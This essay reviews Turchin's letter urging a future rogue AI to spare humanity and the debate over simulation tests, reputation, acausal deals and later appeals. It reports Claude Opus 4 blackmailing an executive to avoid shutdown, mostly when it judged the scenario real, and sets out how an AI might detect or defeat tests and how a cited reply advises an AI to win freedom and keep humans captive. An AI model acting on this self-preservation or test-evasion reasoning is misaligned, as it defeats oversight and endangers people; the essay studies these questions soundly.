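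The reader was right about hints, because a faithful simulation of Earth would have the same Moon and meteorite as the original, so neither helps an AI tell which one it is in. The letter doesn't help either, since a faithful simulation would include it too. An AI can learn from it at most that some humans want such tests.

Current models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in an evaluation.

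This supports the assumption that suspicion of a test can go with better behaviour. But the researchers sorted the runs by the model's stated belief rather than assigning that belief, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Turchin's argument also depends on an AI behaving well while it still thinks its surroundings are probably real. A model that decided which possibility was likelier and acted only on that one would ignore a 0.5 per cent chance of a test. Nothing in the result suggests that Claude was considering what the owners of a simulation might do to it.

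An AI might try to find out whether it is in a simulation by killing people and seeing whether anyone intervened. This would be a poor experiment, because killing people would fail any test the AI was under. If nobody intervened, the simulation's owners might still be letting it run to the end. Harmless experiments are more of a problem for Turchin. Soares thinks an AI could recognise the real world by the enormous computing power available there, for instance by solving problems too large for any simulation, or by watching how markets react to superhuman trades. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that people could run today, but not for those run by a civilisation spanning many galaxies. His rule against testing is meant for an AI that is still too weak to be sure of beating such a civilisation.

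A reader suggested that a rogue AI might run its own simulations to confuse a friendly AI. Turchin replied that this would take the energy of a million galaxies, far more than sparing humanity would. He conceded that such a contest might lead rogue AIs to torture simulated humans as a bargaining tactic.

Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on Matolcsi's post, described a counter-simulation that would need far less. Suppose that humans have a small chance p of winning, and that they run s simulations if they do. A rogue AI that wins could run crude simulations of young AIs that are free to do as they like. To leave its younger self with a probability of only about q of being in a human test, it needs roughly

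s × p ÷ q

of them. If humans have a 1 per cent chance and would run a million simulations, the AI can bring q down to about 10 per cent with 100,000. They can be short, since they only have to fool an AI that has not yet grown up.

Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would matter, because a paperclip maximizer should choose the policy that yields the most real paperclips across all the worlds it might be in. Matolcsi agrees that for such an AI, a million rewards of ten planets each are worth the same as one reward of ten million planets. He wants many simulations in case the AI reasons more like a person and asks which world it is probably in. For a strict maximizer, the remaining argument is a trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. The smaller the humans' chance of winning, the less they can get from this trade. Bushnaq thought it might gain them only a year.

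### Reputation in the real world

Hobson's objection doesn't apply to the reputation argument, because that argument doesn't depend on the AI being in a simulation. Other AIs in the real world might refuse to trade with an AI, or might attack it, because of how it treated the people who made it. Either response would reduce the number of real paperclips it could make.

Turchin takes the idea of alien AIs as an audience from Bostrom's 2016 paper "Hail Mary and value porosity". Bostrom suggested that humans who could not specify a good goal might give their AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Turchin's message is instead meant for an AI whose goal is already wrong, and his argument requires only that someone might be observing the AI.

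The observer could also be a second AI that people in another country have built in secret. Turchin also considers the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens are already watching the Earth without interfering, and argues that they would value the civilisation they are preserving. If there are no such observers nearby, the AI may have to wait a long time to meet aliens. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest aliens expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away. A patient paperclip maximizer would still care about that meeting, but it might doubt that anyone would find out what it had done to humans so long before.

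One reader thought an AI should start cooperating early, since it might later be unable to prove that it could be trusted. Turchin agreed, and compared this to the way a person's reputation begins at school. He added that behaving badly only when nobody will ever know is a poor strategy, because it requires complete knowledge of the future. This argument is persuasive for an AI with rivals on Earth. It is weaker for an AI that has taken over the planet and controls most of the records, although that AI still can't retrieve the light and radio signals that have already left.

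Observers who learned how an AI had treated humans would also have to care. Turchin notes that people judge one another by how they treat pets, children and employees. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations (2025)* applies a similar idea to simulations, in which strong agents are tested on whether they protect weak ones. But Soares doubts that alien AIs would punish an AI for exploiting a species that could neither understand nor resist it. They would want to know whether it keeps agreements with those who can check on it, which it could do while betraying humans.

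An AI that gives up a hundred-billionth of its resources to spare humans has not shown that it would keep an agreement that required a large sacrifice. But an AI that kills its makers to save so little gives other AIs a reason to be wary of it. The reputation argument therefore gives an AI a stronger reason not to exterminate humans than to treat them as generously as Turchin hopes.

### Payment for being created

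Turchin also argues that an AI owes humans something for its existence. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver won't take a traveller to town unless he expects the traveller to pay. Likewise, Turchin says, people would not build an AI if they expected no benevolence from it. If others built one instead, it would be a different AI with a different goal, so each AI depends on its own makers.

Unlike the driver, who can read the traveller's intentions, AI developers cannot read an AI's. Soares imagines two AIs that look alike to their makers, only one of which will keep its side of the bargain. The makers release both, and the one that breaks it ends up with more paperclips. An AI's later conduct could affect whether its makers create it only if they could predict that conduct accurately. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI so well could probably build a friendly one instead. *If Anyone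 Builds It's AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* adds that a superintelligence has no practical reason to keep its word once nobody can punish it.

The "AI Elf" deal extends this bargain to everyone. Humans promise to build superintelligence as soon as they can, without dangerous goals, and in return the AI treats them benevolently, whatever its goal. Turchin devised the deal by reversing Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI will punish people who could have helped to create it and didn't. He thinks hope of a better future already motivates people, while threats of remote punishment do not. Everybody has to receive the reward, because if helpers received two million dollars and others only one million, the others would in effect be punished. The deal asks for a thousandth of the AI's resources rather than a millionth, so with Turchin's 0.5 per cent chance of a test, the AI's expected return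 is only five times what it gives up, instead of 5,000 times.

The human side of the deal is not very credible. Turchin says that without a deal, people would ban AI research and die out through nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but developers are building AI without waiting for one. His promise to build AI as soon as possible also conflicts with his first line of defence, preventing or delaying its creation.

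Slepnev objected that an acausal deal requires each side to verify what the other will do. The AI can learn what humans did by reading history, but humans cannot check what the AI will do. The letter comes closest to an answer when it adds third parties (aliens, simulation owners or the AI's own successors) who will judge whether to trust the AI by how it treated humans. If these observers exist and care, the AI has a reason to be kind even without a deal with humans, but otherwise nobody can enforce the deal.

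## How readers responded, and whether a text can change an AI's behaviour

Turchin posted version 0.7 as a draft and asked readers whether the idea was sane, what other messages he could add, where his logic failed and how to improve his English. Slepnev replied four days later, on 29 November 2017, that the idea was interesting but that a mildly superhuman mind could easily dismiss most of the arguments. He advised Turchin to drop the ghosts and UFOs.

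Turchin's Young AI is more or less a mildly superhuman mind, so if Slepnev was right, the letter fails with its main addressee. Slepnev's advice about ghosts is also relevant to Turchin's habit of piling up weak arguments. An AI couldn't judge each argument entirely separately, because Turchin doesn't derive several of his probabilities and it would have to take them on trust. Bringing in ghosts could therefore make it trust his other arguments less.

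Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) announced the results in January. They had received over 40 entries, and they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 and divided it among six people, who did not include Turchin. Scott Garrabrant won the first prize of $5,000 for a taxonomy of the ways in which optimising for a proxy can go wrong, and the other five winners received $2,000 each. Two of those five wrote on subjects close to Turchin's. Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal to deflect threats. Caspar Oesterheld studied which decision theories would arise from environments like those used to train AI, which matters for the letter because an AI with the wrong decision theory would have no reason to accept an acausal deal. Both asked how to build an AI, whereas Turchin assumes that someone has already built it badly. The judges explained what they liked about the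 winning entries, and one of them later summarised, in a separate post, the feedback they had typically sent to participants.

Turchin later remarked that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were sceptical and did not read past the title. The letter attracted a little press, including a short notice in MIT Technology Review and a 2021 profile in proto.life. In the profile, Turchin described how an AI might pay employees of a DNA-synthesis company to do small jobs and combine their work into a lethal virus. It was odd for him to publicise this scenario, because he had warned that a Young AI might take stories of AI attacks as recommendations.

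### A biased author and a shorter message

A reader on the EA Forum objected that Turchin was highly motivated to argue against extermination whether or not he was right, so his arguments were weak evidence at best. Turchin answered that offers are different, because if he promises an AI ten paperclips for sparing his life, his wish to live is a reason to expect him to keep the promise. The reader replied that Turchin might be bargaining in bad faith. Turchin thought an AI should analyse arguments before discounting them, and that caring about the outcome might have helped him find good ones.

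Turchin's bias matters less for arguments the AI can check. It can calculate for itself what share of the inner solar system's mass 100 billion tons is, but it can't check his estimate of a one-in-ten chance that a simulation is testing its behaviour, so his motives are a good reason to doubt that estimate. His motives also affect which arguments he looked for. An AI that read forty arguments for sparing humans, all collected by a human, would have to consider how many opposing arguments he had missed.

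Turchin's point about offers holds only while the AI can still hurt him. If the AI could otherwise kill him, his wish to live gives him a reason to hand over ten paperclips. But Nelson's promise would have to be carried out in a future where a friendly AI has already won and there is no longer anyone to deter, so the fear that led someone to make the promise would give them no reason to keep it.

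On LessWrong, another reader wondered whether Turchin needed to write so much. It might be enough to tell a rogue AI that there may be reasons for benevolence it has not considered, and let it find them. An AI clever enough to understand the letter could probably extend the list, and would concentrate on whatever was most likely to move it. Turchin gave three reasons for the longer text:

- A Young AI is short of time. In a race with other AIs, even three minutes is long.
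- The details help people understand AI risk. Turchin himself had been surprised by how little human atoms would be worth to an AI.
- The AI cannot deduce what humans have committed themselves to do.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an AI that is too hurried to think of the arguments may also be too hurried to check them. The third is the best, and it persuaded the reader, who suggested looking for more commitments. Turchin listed three: the circuit breakers, Nelson's simulations and the AI Elf deal. A letter containing only these would be much shorter, but it would depend almost entirely on people keeping their word, and Turchin can make promises only for himself.

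### The letters that followed

In 2023 the economist James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* on LessWrong. They cite Turchin's version 0.79 throughout and keep his main arguments: option value, the possibility that the AI is in a simulation, how aliens and other AIs might judge it, acausal trade, and how little it would lose by sparing humans. They leave out nearly all his arithmetic and say only that the loss from keeping humans alive is "likely tiny".

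Some of their additions are new kinds of argument. An AI that seizes human property might weaken the property rights it will later want other AIs to respect. It might have misunderstood its own goal, or hidden the goal from itself so that nobody could use it for blackmail. There might be a universal morality it has yet to discover. They also suggest that a paperclip maximizer could set its internal count of paperclips to infinity, treat its goal as achieved and shut down, though this would only appeal to an AI that cared about the count rather than the paperclips themselves.

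The *Appeal* is also gentler than Turchin's letter in one respect. Its four authors promise to be kind to any simulated superintelligence that respects humanity, if they ever have power over one, but admit they can't guarantee that others will do the same. They don't promise to switch off those that don't respect humanity, though they warn that exterminating humanity might end the simulation. A reader who showed the *Appeal* to Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that the chatbot called some of the arguments speculative and said an AI might take some as threats or blackmail.

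Turchin endorsed the *Appeal* as better suited to the general public and to Sydney, the Bing chatbot. He said he had declared all later messages to AI invalid unless he authorised them, so he had to endorse this one to stay consistent. A reader compared him with Moses, who told the Israelites to add nothing to the commandments, and pointed out that Christianity, Islam and Mormonism had followed anyway.

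Other readers repeated Slepnev's complaint that a superintelligence would already know all this. One wrote as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. The AI said it would probably keep humans "in some form" while it was unsure of their use, but it expected to settle on the best strategy before long and advised humans not to count on its uncertainty. Another reader, whose anxiety about AI had been severe enough to require hospital treatment, found the arguments reassuring, which is a benefit but has no bearing on what an AI would do.

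Then a LessWrong user answered the *Appeal* almost point by point with reasons not to preserve humanity, including advice for an AI on how to win its freedom. The reply makes some strong points, noting that the *Appeal* offered no calculation to show that reviving humans would take more resources than keeping them, and that conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. The user argued that a few thousand people in a space habitat would serve nearly every purpose in the *Appeal*, and that an AI could cut off their air if they rebelled, but conceded that the captives would be unhappy for a few generations. This plan spells out Slepnev's "lab rats" objection and shows why some readers feared that such appeals might preserve humans in bad conditions.

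The reply is weaker on simulations. The user called the argument religion for AIs and said that an AI that believes it may be under test will never be free, so it should take the risk, because nothing else can free it. But that assumes the AI values freedom above everything else. A paperclip maximizer wants freedom only to make paperclips, and it would weigh the chance of losing everything against the little it would give up by sparing people. The user made a better point in asking why the simulators should be on humanity's side. They might be AIs that want to see whether humans try to enslave AI.

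Turchin commented that he did not endorse this one. Another reader asked whether LessWrong should allow such writing, and someone replied that a superintelligence could take a ban into account. Anyone who publishes arguments for AIs to read faces the problem that the counter-arguments will be published too.

Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral researcher at Goldsmiths in London, revised the *Appeal* as an *Epistle to the Successor*, copying some passages word for word. The largest change is that the *Epistle* asks the AI not to enslave people, make them suffer materially more than they ordinarily do, or damage the ecological conditions they need, as well as not to kill them. This addresses the worry about people being kept in bad conditions as far as wording can, but the arguments still don't support the larger request. An AI that kept a few thousand people for their information would still have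 little reason to keep them happy.

Chakrabarti also leaves out the suggestion about the infinite count and Roko's basilisk, which one of the *Appeal*'s readers had called dangerous. The *Epistle* instead makes more of a positive case for humans, arguing that they interpret the world in ways that might complement the AI's own and that a living Earth might impress aliens more than another megastructure would. It asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years, and accepts that AIs may eventually control the future. A delay is easier to grant than permanent protection, but option value gives the AI a reason to wait only until it has learned what it needs, which might take a fast AI much less than a century.

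Both later letters end with something close to the one-sentence message. The *Appeal* asks the AI to write the reasons for helping humanity that it would itself find most persuasive. Chakrabarti changes this to the reasons a representative human would find most persuasive, which seems a mistake, since the human doesn't need persuading.

### Whether an AI will have read the letter

Turchin expected any self-improving AI to seek out what people had written about AI. But today's language models first process most texts during training, when they learn to predict the words in an enormous collection of documents chosen by their developers. Five years after the letter appeared, a reader asked whether it was in such a collection, and noted that The Pile, a public training dataset, included material from PhilPapers. Turchin replied that he had put the letter on PhilPapers before 2021.

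This makes it likely that some models trained on the letter, although nobody in the discussion checked the dataset itself. It would have been an early version, because The Pile was assembled before 2021 and Turchin dated version 0.79 September 2021. A model trained on The Pile would therefore not have been trained on his reply to Hobson or his argument about power supplies. Turchin asks the AI to use the latest version, but an AI can't choose which version it is trained on.

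Turchin reported that ChatGPT had information about the letter but had "hilariously inverted the idea". He wants future minds to be kind to humans, but ChatGPT described humans being kind to future minds. Prompted with his name and the words "Message to any", it completed the title as a message to any future intelligence about "how to be kind to the future", and described an article urging people to preserve knowledge, protect life, think in long time scales, behave ethically and be open to new ideas.

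"Knew" is too strong, because nothing in the answer is specific to the letter. It doesn't mention paperclips, simulations or atoms, and a system that had never encountered the text could have guessed as much from half the title. One failed prompt doesn't prove that the letter was missing from the training data either, since a model may train on a document and be unable to recall it. The test does suggest that adding a text to a dataset is a poor way to ensure that an AI can recall the text's arguments when it needs them.

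An AI that can search the web can open the current version of the letter and work through it, much as Turchin imagined, without having to remember it. But it has to look for the letter first, and an AI that has already decided that humans are an obstacle may see no reason to.

### Persuading a reader and training a model

A text can affect an AI in two ways. An AI that reads the letter while deciding what to do can weigh its arguments and, if they are good, may change its plans while keeping its goal, as Turchin intended. A text used in training instead makes some patterns of words and behaviour slightly more likely, whether its arguments are good or bad. A thousand poor arguments may therefore have more influence in training than one sound argument, even though the sound one could persuade a careful reader to reject the rest.

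The letter suits the first purpose much better than the second. It portrays an AI that feels nothing for humans and has to be bargained with, and a model could learn that portrayal along with the plea. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models behave badly partly because they were trained on many descriptions of AIs behaving badly. Turchin had a related fear in 2017, that an AI might mistake warnings for advice. One reader of the *Appeal* thought that telling an AI it may be in a simulation could make it more deceptive. That concern seems reasonable, because a model might learn to behave well only because someone might be watching.

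Another of Turchin's readers came closer to what might help in training. This reader argued that people teach children benevolence by showing them kindness in many situations and rewarding it, not by giving them a definition, and that machine learning already works in a similar way. The reader also wanted messages to AI to describe a future in which humans and AIs do well together.

Experiments on older Claude models give this idea some support. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved in fictional dilemmas of its own. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the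 test improved the model's score, but not its results on separate audits.

So the right texts can change how a model behaves in situations they don't describe. Material explaining how to act and why helped somewhat, which is encouraging for Turchin because he too gives reasons, not just instructions. But Anthropic chose its material and deliberately trained the models on it, while the letter is one document in a very large collection that also includes a rebuttal of it. And the constitution sets out how Claude should behave, whereas Turchin tells an AI that it can keep any goal as long as it spares humans while pursuing it.

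Even deliberate training on cases similar to the test had a narrow effect, so a letter that no developer has singled out for training probably won't change much.

A text that worked in this way would help give the AI better goals before it was finished. That would make it part of alignment, at level 1 of Turchin's ladder, rather than a last defence. He put messages at level 4, for an AI that is already loose. None of these experiments tested his letter or involved a superintelligent AI. A paperclip maximizer that has escaped with its goal intact has already had all the training humans will give it, so the letter would have to persuade it.
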